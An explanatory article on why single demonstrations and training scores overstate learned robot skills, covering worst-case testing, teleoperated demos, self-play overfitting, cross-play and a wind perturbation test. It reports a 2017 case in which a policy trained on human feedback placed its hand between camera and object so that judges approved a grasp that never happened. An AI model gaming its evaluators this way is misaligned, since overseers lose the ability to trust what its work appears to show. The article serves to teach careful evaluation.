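# Why learned robot skills can be fragile, and how to test them beyond one successful run

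## What one successful run can and cannot show

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial, error and reward. The agent receives observations, such as a walking robot's joint angles, speeds and the direction of gravity, and responds to each with an action, such as a target angle for every joint. A formula written by the designers converts what happens next into a number, the reward, which might be high while the robot stands upright and sharply negative when it falls. A learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. The result is a policy, a learned rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the agent observes into its next action. An episode is one complete attempt at the task, or one match.

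Robots need an enormous amount of practice to learn this way, and they break, so most of the practice takes place in a simulator, a program that computes how bodies move, collide and slip. For the robot hand in OpenAI's *Learning dexterity*, engineers used 6,144 processor cores and eight graphics chips to collect about one hundred years of experience in 50 hours. No simulator matches the world exactly, so engineers use domain randomisation, which means varying the simulator's physics and appearance during training so that the policy copes with the real world. Even small omissions from the simulator can make a robot fail. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) reports that a real two-legged robot called Bolt collapsed at once unless the simulator had accurately modelled the friction in its joints.

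When the task is a fight or a game, the agent also needs an opponent. In self-play, it trains against current or earlier copies of itself, or against a partner that learns alongside it. Nobody has to build these opponents separately, and they improve at the same pace as the agent, but they are the only ones it ever faces.

Whatever the method, the policy is known to have succeeded only under its training conditions. A policy that learned in an ideal environment may fail catastrophically after small changes to the task or when an adversary interferes, according to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of the theory.

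### Average and worst case

A film of a robot that stays on its feet after a shove records one episode. Competence is a claim about many episodes: success over a stated range of conditions. Write c for a condition (the force of the push, its direction, the floor, the opponent) and S(π, c) for the probability that policy π completes the task in an episode under that condition. The average-case performance is the expected success rate when conditions turn up with the frequencies of some distribution D:

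A(π) = E[S(π, c)], with c drawn from D

The worst-case performance over a set C of allowed conditions is the lowest success rate anywhere in the set:

W(π) = min S(π, c), over all c in C

In *RRLS*, a suite of simulated tasks for testing robustness, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) define the same two measures using accumulated reward instead of success. They also note that domain randomisation maximises the average over the simulator's settings, not the worst case.

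Liu (2026), in *RecoverFormer*, trained a policy to keep a simulated Unitree G1, a 35 kg humanoid, standing when pushed. The tests pushed its torso for a tenth of a second from eight directions, with 200 episodes at each force. An episode counted as a success if the robot never tilted past 45 degrees and stood stably again within ten seconds. It recovered in 100% of episodes at 50 and 100 newtons, 85% at 150, 79% at 200, and 68% at both 250 and 300 (300 newtons is a little less than the robot's weight). The same policy's average success rate depends on how often each force occurs. It is about 83% if all six forces are equally likely, but 98.4% if 95% of the pushes are 100 newtons or less and the rest are 300 newtons. The worst case over the six forces is 68% either way.

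The 68% recovery rate pools pushes from eight directions, so it doesn't show whether the policy is weak in one of them. A policy that always fell when pushed from one direction and recovered about 78% of the time from the other seven would have the same rate. That example is hypothetical, but direction does matter on real robots. In a test of more than 300 pushes with a force-measuring stick, Bolt withstood harder pushes from the back and sides than from the front and most of the corners. Liu's exact percentages also call for some caution, because two tables in the paper give different recovery rates for a 150-newton push, 85% and 93.5%, under what looks like the same unmodified setting. Liu does not explain the difference.

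A policy that is optimal under normal physics can do very badly when the physics changes. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2021) proves this using only two versions of the physics, one of them normal. The worst-case return of the policy that is optimal under the normal version, meaning its return under whichever version suits it less, can fall short of the most robust policy's by an amount proportional to 1/(1 − γ). Here γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. No policy's shortfall can exceed that order of magnitude, so in the worst case the normally optimal policy can do as badly, in order of magnitude, as one that acts at random. The proof shows that such tasks exist, but how common they are has to be measured.

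One successful run doesn't show how strong an impact a robot can reliably withstand. In *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor*, Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2023) struck the humanoid robot Digit 36 times with a compressed-air ram while it stepped in place. Under a partly learned controller, the robot stayed up after an impact at 3.214 metres per second and fell after one at 3.216. Under the manufacturer's own controller, it fell at 3.89 and recovered at 4.23, so someone who saw only the recovery would have wrongly concluded that 3.89 was safe. Weng and colleagues did not investigate why the results varied this way, but one possibility is the phase of the step at the moment of impact, which they deliberately left uncontrolled.

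### Selected attempts, arranged scenes, familiar opponents

A video of a successful run can mislead because the robot was lucky. People can mislead viewers far more, sometimes unintentionally, through their choices of what to publish, what to put in front of the robot, whom it faces and who controls it.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 10% of episodes and its makers film 20 independent attempts. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the makers have about an 88% chance of filming at least one success. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time would almost certainly produce one too. A successful clip is therefore only about 1.14 times as likely to exist if the policy is the better one, and a viewer who knows that somebody picked the best of 20 attempts should hardly change their mind on seeing it. If the makers had instead announced a single attempt in advance and filmed it, success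 would have been nine times as likely with the better policy. To work out how many announced attempts they need to estimate a success rate, testers can use confidence intervals, the ranges of rates compatible with a given count of successes.

Camera cuts make it even easier to show only successes. Suppose a task has three steps and the policy succeeds at each 10% of the time. Filming all three in one unbroken shot takes 1,000 attempts on average, while an editor who can join separate clips needs about 30. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, points to one very impressive demonstration with a suspicious number of camera cuts, and notes that a video may show the only success in 100 attempts or make a robot look faster and more reliable than it is.

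Viewers of a successful clip cannot tell whether the robot often fails or never does, and publishing the success rate removes most of that problem. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) describes how the startup Physical Intelligence demonstrated ten of the 15 household tasks in a challenge set by the roboticist Benjie Holson, within three and a half months of taking it up. The robot succeeded 52% of the time and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks. At that success rate, three attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one successful clip.

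A demonstration under narrow conditions can mislead even if nobody picks out the best runs. Liu's policy fell in almost a third of the hardest pushes on an open floor, but it recovered from every push of 100 to 300 newtons when the simulation placed walls nearby. Complete, uncut footage of those pushes near walls would show no falls. Stage performances have the same weakness. In February 2026, dancing humanoids from the Chinese company Unitree performed spins and backflips on television with nobody steering them, but the robotics executive Brian Machado told the newsletter Understanding AI that on a stage "the floor doesn't do anything". Objects in a warehouse may slide, bend, or be new to the robot. The newsletter's correspondent watched a robot from the company Galbot pick medicines from shelves in China, and learned that Galbot had to train it again for each new item.

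The opponent is also a test condition, so wins against a familiar opponent show how a policy performs only in a narrow set of conditions. A rock-paper-scissors policy that always plays rock has a 100% success rate against a partner that always plays scissors, but its worst case over all possible opponents is zero because it always loses to paper. Agents trained in self-play can overfit to their partners in a similar but less obvious way, and a highlight reel of wins against those partners cannot reveal it.

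### A person at the controls

In teleoperation, a person controls the robot from a distance, often with a headset or a motion-capture suit. Even when a teleoperated success is real, most of the skill is the operator's.

A well-known recent case is Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus. At an event near Los Angeles in October 2024, several of the robots poured drinks, gave high fives and played rock, paper, scissors with guests. Sources in the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla Optimus bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024) said that employees elsewhere oversaw many of these interactions, although the robots walked without outside control. By one account, Elon Musk had asked for the robots only about three weeks earlier, which left no time to prepare the software. Musk did not mention the operators in his webcast remarks, and an investment manager, Gene Munster, later wrote that he had been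 "fooled". Axios' *Tesla Optimus humanoid robot needed human help at AI event* (2024) reported that an Optimus engineer, Milan Kovac, then acknowledged the human assistance.

Once an audience knows that a person may be controlling a robot remotely, any demonstration becomes hard to interpret. In December 2025, an Optimus handing out water bottles in Miami knocked some off a table, raised both hands towards its head and fell backwards. *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that some viewers took the gesture for an operator pulling off a headset. It is not known whether they were right. Musk has said that nobody was controlling the robot in other appearances, including a kung fu display at a film premiere.

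The practice predates the current wave of humanoids and is not limited to one company. Hizook, a robotics blog, complained in 2012 that Stanford's PR1 robot was teleoperated throughout a video and that viewers had no way of knowing. In an AFP report in The Standard (2026), a supplier of robot cameras said that most humanoids the public sees are either teleoperated or restricted to very specific paths and chores. That is one insider's impression, but the report also describes a person off to the side steering Neo, which the company 1X had launched as a robot ready for the home. Some videos don't show a real robot at all. In 2026 a software firm called Qualia posted a clip of a humanoid washing dishes, and its founder conceded under questioning that the machine was not real, according to Futurism's *Google DeepMind Partner Admits Its Video of a Humanoid Robot Is Fake*.

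### The grasp that never happened

In every case with a real robot, something did succeed, but viewers inferred too much from it. In a 2017 experiment, the task only looked successful from the camera's viewpoint, and neither an editor nor an operator had created that impression.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train agents on goals that are easy to recognise but hard to write as a formula. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which came closer to the goal. A neural network learned to predict these choices by assigning a reward to each moment, so that the clip with the higher total was more likely to be preferred. The agent trained on the predicted reward while people kept judging new clips. According to OpenAI's own account, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot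 learned a backflip from about 900 such judgements, which took less than an hour of one person's time.

In one grasping task, a robot was supposed to pick up an object. The policy it learned instead placed the hand between the camera and the object, so that the robot only appeared to be holding it. People judging from a flat image could not see the gap, so they approved the pose as they would have approved a true grasp, and training reinforced it. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could estimate depth.

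When a robot is trained on the judgements of people watching video, training selects for convincing video, so more footage from the same angle does not help test the skill. A measurement that does not depend on their judgement, such as whether the object left the table when the hand rose, would have revealed that the grasp was empty.

### What a demonstration does prove

Human intuition is a poor guide to how much a genuine success shows. Karol Hausman, a roboticist and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told Understanding AI in 2026 that people, himself included, "are not very good at judging progress in robotics". He said that robots perform acrobatics few humans could attempt, while picking up a Coke can is very difficult for them. People judge tasks by how hard they would find them, but different tasks are hard for robots. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot maker iRobot, makes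 a related point in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*. One of his laws is that people who see a system perform one task immediately estimate its competence at related tasks, and usually estimate far too high.

In *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient*, the slides for a 2025 talk, Brooks (2025) estimates that a technology needs ten or more years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration before it works 99.9% of the time, and another ten for each further nine, such as 99.99%. This is a rule of thumb from one career, and Brooks's present company sells wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for customers. Still, the improvement required is large, because going from a 52% success rate to 99.9% means cutting failures by a factor of 480.

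A real success without a human steering still proves that the hardware and the policy together can do the task at least once, so S(π, c) is above zero for the condition on film. Random joint movements will practically never produce a backflip, so a single backflip is strong evidence of some learned skill, whatever the success rate. Some claims need only one success. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot covered 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, when the fastest the year before had taken more than 20. Slower attempts would not undo that result, and it came in a public competition, which Newman considers harder to cherry-pick than a company's video.

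Teleoperated demonstrations also show what a robot's hardware can do, provided the audience knows they are teleoperated. If a person can pour drinks through Optimus, then its arms, hands and motors are good enough for pouring drinks, and the missing part is the policy. The Morgan Stanley analyst Adam Jonas read the 2024 event this way, as a display of agility and range of movement. The PR1 film supports the same inference. The Hizook writer who criticised the video for being unlabelled also considered the robot an amazing piece of hardware, and the PR1 led to the well-known PR2.

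One failure, like one success, is weak evidence of average performance. The fall in Miami doesn't show how often Optimus falls, and Digit's fall at 3.89 metres per second did not mean that it would fall at 4.23. But a single fall does disprove a worst-case claim, such as that a robot always recovers. No number of recoveries under chosen conditions can prove that claim, because the robot might still fall with a push, floor or opponent that nobody tried.

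## Training scores, self-play and the wind test, 2015 to 2018

Between 2015 and 2018, researchers usually backed a claim of learned skill with a training score, the average reward an agent collected in the environment where it had practised. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) called this customary and argued that it gives little insight into how an agent copes with anything new. One of the field's most famous results, the Deep Q-Network of 2015, learned many Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, and its makers tested it on the same games. Researchers usually tested simulated robots on OpenAI Gym, a free collection of tasks in which jointed bodies learn to swim, hop or walk.

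A training score can mislead even about the task it measures. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* that a policy can earn a return (accumulated reward) of about 130 in the Gym task Swimmer by curling up and flailing. Its learning curve climbs and levels off like that of a policy that has learned to swim. Three of the four algorithms they compared averaged less than 130 on this task, and the averages don't show whether those policies were swimming badly or flailing. Henderson and colleagues recommended showing recordings of the learned policy next to its score.

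### Four results that undermined the training score

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. For *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver and colleagues trained agents on the ordinary game with A3C, a leading algorithm of the time, then moved the paddle up by a few pixels and tested them without further training. The agents averaged 0.60 points per episode when they saw only the image, and 11.10 when they also received labels for the objects in it. The team's own system, which learns rules of cause and effect between objects and plans with them, averaged 41.42.

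That comparison is famous but has two weaknesses. Kansky and colleagues give no score for A3C on the ordinary game, so we can't work out how many points it lost when the paddle was moved. The agents had also practised for only 200,000 frames. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, addressed both problems by testing agents that had practised for 200 million frames and reporting scores for each game before and after the change. Most of the changes made a game easier. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped the cars. In Pong, they froze the opponent's paddle whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent. This should not affect a player who watches the ball, but the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, and agents had learned to rely on the paddle's position instead.

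IMPALA, the most robust of the image-based agents, lost more than half of its performance on 10 of 15 altered games, and the others lost more. About 130 people practised the original games for 10 to 15 minutes and then played the same altered games, and their scores rose on 13 of the 15. These results support the Breakout result. Blüml and colleagues have since made such tests easier by publishing more than 224 variations of 33 games, but they write that researchers still rarely run them.

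Simulated walkers had a similar weakness. A Gym walker starts each episode upright and close to its normal stride, so it practises almost nothing else. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) found that these walkers did well until a small disturbance knocked them out of that narrow range, when they fell and could not get up. They also showed that very simple policies, which multiply the observations by a learned table of numbers, could compete with neural networks on most of the tasks, so high scores on those tasks required less than people had assumed.

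Their remedy was to vary the starting states. Some episodes began with the walker lying on the ground, so it had to learn to get up as well as walk. They then pushed the walker and a one-legged hopper for half a second along the line of movement and measured how far each still travelled. None of the policies had been pushed in training, and varied starting states were important for the best results. Benchmark designers were slow to adopt this practice. Three years later, *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found that the common walking benchmarks still started from nearly identical states, and that policies trained on them often failed when started from others.

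Henderson and colleagues showed that training scores can depend heavily on the random seed, a number that fixes the agent's initial settings and the random choices that follow. They trained an algorithm called TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a task in which a two-legged body learns to sprint, and changed only the seed. When they averaged the results in two groups of five, the two learning curves differed so much that a statistical test gave odds of under 1 in 500 for a gap that size by chance (p = 0.0016). Ten results can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some splits will show larger gaps than others, so this shows what can happen more than how often it does. Scores also varied between three published implementations of TRPO, which scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah with the same settings.

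A difference between two algorithms tested with three seeds each could thus have been due to luck. Some authors also reported only their best few training runs, which Henderson and colleagues called potentially misleading. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) noted that every paper they had reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer, and explained how to calculate how many a comparison needs. Researchers now normally repeat an experiment over several seeds and publish the spread, but results still vary between seeds. In *GzDRL* (2026), a simulated drone learning to hover had identical learning curves in five training runs with the same seed, but widely scattered curves with five different seeds.

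Cobbe and colleagues measured memorisation directly. They built CoinRun, a platform game in which a character must get past obstacles to reach a coin, with a practically unlimited supply of generated levels. They trained nine agents for the same number of steps, eight on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and one on new levels throughout. They then tested each agent for 10,000 episodes on its training levels and 10,000 on levels it had never seen, and repeated the experiment five times.

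| Levels in training | Success on training levels | Success on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 72.5% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% |
| unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% |

The agent with the highest training score was the worst of the nine on new levels. A larger neural network narrowed the gap between training and new levels, reaching 95.9% on new levels after training on 4,000 levels, but when trained on 100 levels it did no better than the small one.

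Many later benchmarks, including Procgen, a set of games by some of the same researchers, generate their levels so that training and test levels can differ. This is an improvement, but CoinRun's test levels come from the same generator as its training levels, so the test estimates average performance over that generator's output. It does not measure how a learned skill holds up when the paddle is moved or somebody pushes the robot.

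### Two bodies and four games

The training score is even less informative when an agent trains against an opponent. An agent that plays an equally skilled opponent wins about half of the matches that don't end in a draw, whether both players are clumsy or expert. Its score can stay flat while its skill grows, or rise because the opponent has got worse.

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) encountered this problem with simulated wrestlers and footballers in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*. They proposed that an agent can learn complex movement in a very simple world if the complexity comes from its opponent, and that an opponent of similar skill always keeps the task at about the right difficulty. They used two bodies, a humanoid with 17 powered joints and a four-legged "ant" with eight, in four two-player games.

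In Run to Goal, two players start face to face, and the first to reach the far side wins. The winner gets 1,000 points and the loser −1,000, and if neither arrives both get −1,000. In You Shall Not Pass, one player tries to get across while the other blocks. A successful blocker gets 1,000 if it is still standing at the end and nothing if it is on the ground. In Sumo, a player wins by knocking the other over or pushing it out of a round ring, and both get −1,000 for a draw. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out. The defender gets 1,000 for a save, plus 500 for touching the ball and 500 for staying on its feet, because Bansal and colleagues found that these bonuses produced more realistic defending.

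A beginner that moves at random will practically never win any of these games, so a reward for winning alone would give it nothing to learn from. Bansal and colleagues therefore began with a reward for basic movement and faded it out. At step t of an episode that ends at step T, the agent receives

r(t) = α·s(t) + (1 − α)·R, with the R term paid only when t = T

Here s(t) is the movement reward, R is the result of the match, and α falls steadily to zero over the first 500 rounds of training (1,000 for Kick and Defend), about 10 to 15% of the total. For a sumo humanoid, s(t) is 5 at each step when its body is above a set height and −5 otherwise, minus its distance from the centre of the ring and small penalties for effort and impacts.

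To check that fading out the movement reward mattered, the researchers trained other agents that kept it throughout, then matched the two kinds over 800 games at intervals during training. The agents with the faded reward won by a clear margin. The others had maximised the movement reward, which was the easy part of their score. Their sumo players learned to stand and move to the centre, their defenders focused on staying upright, and their kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it.

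Bansal and colleagues published videos of the fully trained agents ducking under a raised arm, charging, sidestepping at the edge of the ring and swaying before a kick as if to fool the goalkeeper. The reward had no term for any of these behaviors. But the clips show agents facing familiar opponents, which makes them weak evidence of skill. The rest of the paper contains much better evidence.

### Choosing opponents from the past

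Bansal and colleagues found that when they trained two ants in Run to Goal by always matching the newest version of each, one pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Training went better when each episode used a randomly chosen older version of the opponent, which required each ant to keep beating earlier opponents as it learned.

The parameter δ, set between 0 and 1, controls how old an opponent the rule can pick. If the opponent's latest version is number v, the rule picks a version at random between δv and v. With δ = 1 the agent always plays the latest version, and with δ = 0 it may play any version back to the first. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this rule δ-uniform self-play.

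Bansal and colleagues trained sumo players with four values of δ, then tested them with cross-play, in which an agent faces opponents from other training runs that it has never met. They compared versions with equal amounts of training at 30 points late in training, and ran 800 episodes for each win rate. Each figure below is the share of matches won by the player named at the left of its row.

| Player | Against δ = 1.0 | Against δ = 0.8 | Against δ = 0.5 | Against δ = 0.0 | Average |
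|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, δ = 1.0 | – | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Humanoid, δ = 0.8 | 0.46 | – | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Humanoid, δ = 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.58 | – | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Humanoid, δ = 0.0 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.16 | – | 0.35 |
| Ant, δ = 1.0 | – | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Ant, δ = 0.8 | 0.36 | – | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Ant, δ = 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.39 | – | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Ant, δ = 0.0 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 | – | 0.50 |

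The two win rates in each pairing don't add up to 1 because some matches are draws. The humanoid trained against versions from the more recent half of its opponent's history beat all the others, and the one that always faced the latest version lost to all of them. Ants did best when trained against the whole history, and the other three settings were practically tied. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an untrained ant is still a useful opponent because it stays on its feet in a small ring, whereas an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps, so an agent learns nothing from facing it.

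Some arithmetic supports their guess. Suppose training lasts 4,000 rounds and saves one version per round. With δ = 0, an agent at round v meets version 100 with probability 1/v, and these probabilities sum to about 3.7 over rounds 100 to 4,000. For version 2,000 the sum is only 0.7, so the agent gets about five times as much practice against version 100. A humanoid trained this way wastes much of its practice on opponents that can hardly stand. With δ = 0.5, the probability doubles to 2/v, but the rule drops version 100 after round 200. The sum is then 1.4 for version 100, version 2,000 and every version in between.

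The table's win rates are precise, because each was measured over 800 episodes, but the 30 test points appear to come from a single training run for each value of δ. Another seed might rank the rules in a different order, a problem Henderson and colleagues had just exposed. Later studies did not find that older opponents always help. In *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020), agents trained against the latest, the best or random past opponents were almost evenly matched in RoboSumo, another simulated sumo game, with win rates between 0.49 and 0.51. In the board game Gomoku, agents trained against the latest version won 54% of games against agents trained on random past opponents. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) found that, in a card game, training against the current policy beat training against saved versions by 1.4 to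 6.1 percentage points with two learning algorithms.

Self-play can cycle through the same strategies, which is the main reason to keep some old opponents. In *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020) tracked policies in a simple game under several self-play rules and found that the policies changed in cycles. An agent can drop a defence because its current rival no longer uses the matching attack, and then be helpless when that attack returns. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this danger "strategy collapse". To avoid it, OpenAI Five, which learned the team video game Dota 2, played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past ones.

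### One ball position, one rival

Bansal and colleagues found that their agents overfitted to both the scene and the opponent. Training against older versions of an opponent still exposes an agent to only one opponent.

When the ball in Kick and Defend always started in the same place, the kicker learned to score from there but did badly when the ball and the players started elsewhere. Rajeswaran and colleagues had found the same fault in walkers. When Bansal and colleagues varied the starting positions of the ball and the players widely from the beginning of training, the kicker never learned to kick at all. They had to start with small variations and widen them as training went on. They report that this worked in all four games.

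Agents that trained for a very long time against one rival had a different problem. They became good against that type of opponent but poor against others, such as those trained with a different seed. Their win rates in training also oscillated as each agent adapted to the other's latest change. OpenAI's post on the work, *Competitive Self Play*, says the agents had learned policies "precisely tailored to counter specific opponents" and failed against new ones.

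Bansal and colleagues responded by training a pool of three policies at once. The opponent in each episode was a current or earlier version of a policy chosen at random from the pool. They then had the best policy from the pool play 800 games, at intervals throughout training, against the best of three policies trained separately by ordinary self-play. The policy from the pool was significantly better among humanoids, but the two were about equal among ants. They suspect that ants from different training runs behave too much alike for a pool to offer any variety.

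If Bansal and colleagues are right, a pool helps only as far as its members differ, and the method doesn't guarantee that they will. The policies started from different random settings, which the researchers considered enough, though they mention techniques for making the members differ more. The test also leaves some doubt, because they chose the "best" policy on each side by its average training reward, which depends on how strong its own opponents were, and they compared only one pool with one set of three. The games are therefore much weaker evidence of how often a pool would help than of the fact that one humanoid beat another.

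### Partners from another training run

The same year, researchers at DeepMind put a number on overfitting to a partner. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents together in simple grid worlds and repeated the training several times with nothing changed but the seed. Then they mixed the pairs, matching the first player from one training run with the second player from another, and arranged the results in a square table. Results for partners that had learned together lie on the table's diagonal, and results for strangers lie everywhere else. If D is the average reward on the diagonal and O the average off it, the proportion lost with a stranger is

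R = (D − O) / D

In laser tag, an agent scores a point by hitting the other twice with a beam. On the smallest map, two agents that had trained together scored a total of 30.4 points per episode, while two that had trained separately scored 20.0, a loss of 34%. On the largest map, the totals were 20.2 and 5.7, a loss of 72%. Lanctot and colleagues report a 62.5% loss for the middle map, although their own averages of 23.06 and 9.06 give 61%. They attribute the increase to the larger maps hiding more of the world from each player. In two other games, one about gathering apples and one about reaching a destination, the losses were only 0.3% and 2.2%. Lanctot and colleagues presume that those games hardly require the players to react to each other.

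The agents had trained with the same algorithm, on the same map, for the same time, so only random differences between training runs can explain such losses. However, the measure adds up both players' points. In laser tag, a lower total means that agents that had not trained together hit each other less often, which could partly reflect better dodging. The total does not show which of the two would win.

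Lanctot and colleagues also tried a remedy similar to Bansal's, training each new policy against a mixture of earlier policies instead of a single partner. The loss in score when policies played with others they had not trained with fell to 5.5%, 8.2% and 15% on the three laser-tag maps. Scores between policies trained together fell slightly on two maps and rose on the third.

Cross-play has since become the standard test for agents that must cooperate with partners they have never met. Researchers usually train one program several times with different random seeds, pair the resulting agents, and report the gap between their average scores with their own partners and with partners from other runs. In the cooking game *OvercookedV2* (2025), the gap was almost zero in two kitchen layouts. In another layout, called Forced Coordination, agents did well with their own partners, but some pairings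 across runs failed completely. An average over all pairings would obscure that difference, so the full table of scores is worth publishing.

Researchers disagree about whether pairing agents from separate runs of the same training program is enough to test how well they play with unfamiliar partners. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) argues that it is not, because agents with the same network design may share hidden assumptions about each other, and adds a test against 40 agents from four other training methods. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested this objection for one algorithm. They wrote 22 variants of the same training program, which differed in network design and other details that usually affect results, and kept the 11 that produced competent players. In a cooperative card game,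 agents from separate runs of the same variant averaged 4.89 points together and agents from different variants averaged 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error.

For that algorithm, Other-Play, changing only the seed was therefore a fair substitute for changing the program. But Other-Play is designed to stop agents from forming private conventions, so its agents are less likely than ordinary self-play agents to do badly with an unfamiliar partner. The result is weak evidence about ordinary self-play, and Wolski and colleagues leave open whether it extends to other games and algorithms.

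Cross-play in competitive games is also limited because the opponents were trained to win in general, not to beat the agent under test. It can expose an agent that depends on its familiar rival, but a good result doesn't show how well the agent would do against an opponent that had studied it.

### The wind test

Bansal and colleagues also put a humanoid that had trained only in sumo into an empty ring, replaced its observations of the opponent with zeros, and hit it with gusts of simulated wind. It had never encountered wind in training and could not sense the force directly. For comparison, they applied gusts to a humanoid they had trained to walk, alone, in the standard Gym task.

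Each episode began with 50 steps for the agent to settle. At step 50, a force F hit the agent. The force shrank by 10% at every step and was nearly gone when the next gust arrived 50 steps later. The episode ended when the agent's body dropped to a set height, when the agent left the ring, or after 500 steps. Bansal and colleagues ran 200 episodes for each of five forces. The table gives the average number of steps before the episode ended, with the standard deviation, and then the same averages counted from the first gust.

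| Force F (simulator units) | Sumo agent, total steps | Walker, total steps | Sumo agent, from first gust | Walker, from first gust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 372 ± 146 | 179 ± 54 | 322 | 129 |
| 300 | 327 ± 150 | 139 ± 42 | 277 | 89 |
| 400 | 247 ± 143 | 116 ± 32 | 197 | 66 |
| 500 | 181 ± 114 | 103 ± 23 | 131 | 53 |
| 600 | 123 ± 57 | 95 ± 20 | 73 | 45 |

The sumo agent lasted longer at every force. Each average comes from 200 episodes and has a margin of error of at most about 20 steps, much smaller at the highest force, so chance cannot explain the differences. The 50-step settling period raises both agents' averages. Without it, the sumo agent lasted 2.5 times as long as the walker at force 200 and 1.6 times as long at force 600.

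The 500-step limit, by contrast, probably makes the table understate the sumo agent's lead in light wind. At force 200 the sumo agent's average plus one standard deviation is 518 steps, longer than an episode can last, so many episodes probably ended at the limit with the agent still standing. Its true average time to a fall would then be longer than 372 steps. The walker's results at that force are far below the limit.

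OpenAI's post gives a simpler account, in which the sumo agent managed to stay upright while agents trained to walk "would fall over immediately". The table only partly supports either claim. At force 200, the walker fell on average after the third gust. Even at force 600, it fell on average 45 steps after the first gust, just before the second. A simulation step lasts a small fraction of a second, so a person watching a video might fairly call the fall at force 600 immediate, but hardly the one at force 200. The sumo agent also fell, after an average of 123 steps at force 600, so it typically survived one gust and fell after the second. Bansal and colleagues found that the sumo agent stayed up longer than the walker, but by a margin that shrank as the wind grew stronger.

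The wind test shows that this sumo policy kept its balance longer than this walking policy under a disturbance that neither had practised. It is an early perturbation test, which changes forces, sensors, objects or scenery and measures how much performance drops. Because it used five force levels, it shows how performance declines as the force increases, which a single video of a wrestler in the wind could not. The results also fit the idea that being shoved by opponents teaches a general skill of staying upright.

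The test cannot show that training against opponents caused the difference, because the two agents differed in too many other ways, most importantly in their tasks. The walker had been rewarded for moving forward quickly, and it was walking when the wind hit. The sumo agent had been rewarded early in training for standing near the centre of a ring, and in the test it had to stand. A body in mid-stride is easier to topple than one with both feet planted, so the walker might have done worse even if the two had been equally good at recovering from a push.

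The two agents also faced wind from different directions. The sumo agent met gusts towards the edge of the ring in half of its episodes and towards the centre in the other half. The walker met gusts along its direction of travel in half of its episodes and against it in the other half, and never from the side. Direction matters a good deal for real legged robots, as the push tests on Bolt showed, but it is unclear which agent had the harder task here. The rules did not all favour the sumo agent, because it could also fail by leaving the ring.

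Rajeswaran and colleagues' results suggest another explanation. The walker had trained on a Gym task in which each episode starts from nearly the same upright posture, and they had shown that such walkers are brittle. They had also shown that varied starting states help agents withstand pushes, even without an opponent. A wrestler is often knocked off balance in training, so it goes through many postures, and that variety may be what helps.

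To separate these explanations, researchers could train a third humanoid to stand, with no opponent and with varied starting states, and then test all three in gusts from the same directions. They would also need several training runs of each kind, because the 200 episodes per force all tested one sumo policy and one walking policy, and a different seed might have produced a steadier walker or a clumsier wrestler. Even a better wind test would have left a gap, because wind is not directed at an agent's weak points, and opponents that exploited those points later defeated these same agents.

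## Opponents that search for a weakness, 2019 to 2020

People who want to win a game look for their opponent's weak points if they get enough attempts. In April 2019, OpenAI let thousands of players try this against OpenAI Five, its Dota 2 system.

In Dota 2, two teams of five players compete to destroy the main building in the other team's base. Each player controls a hero with its own abilities. On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. The rules allowed only 17 of the game's 117 heroes and left out items that let a player control several units at once.

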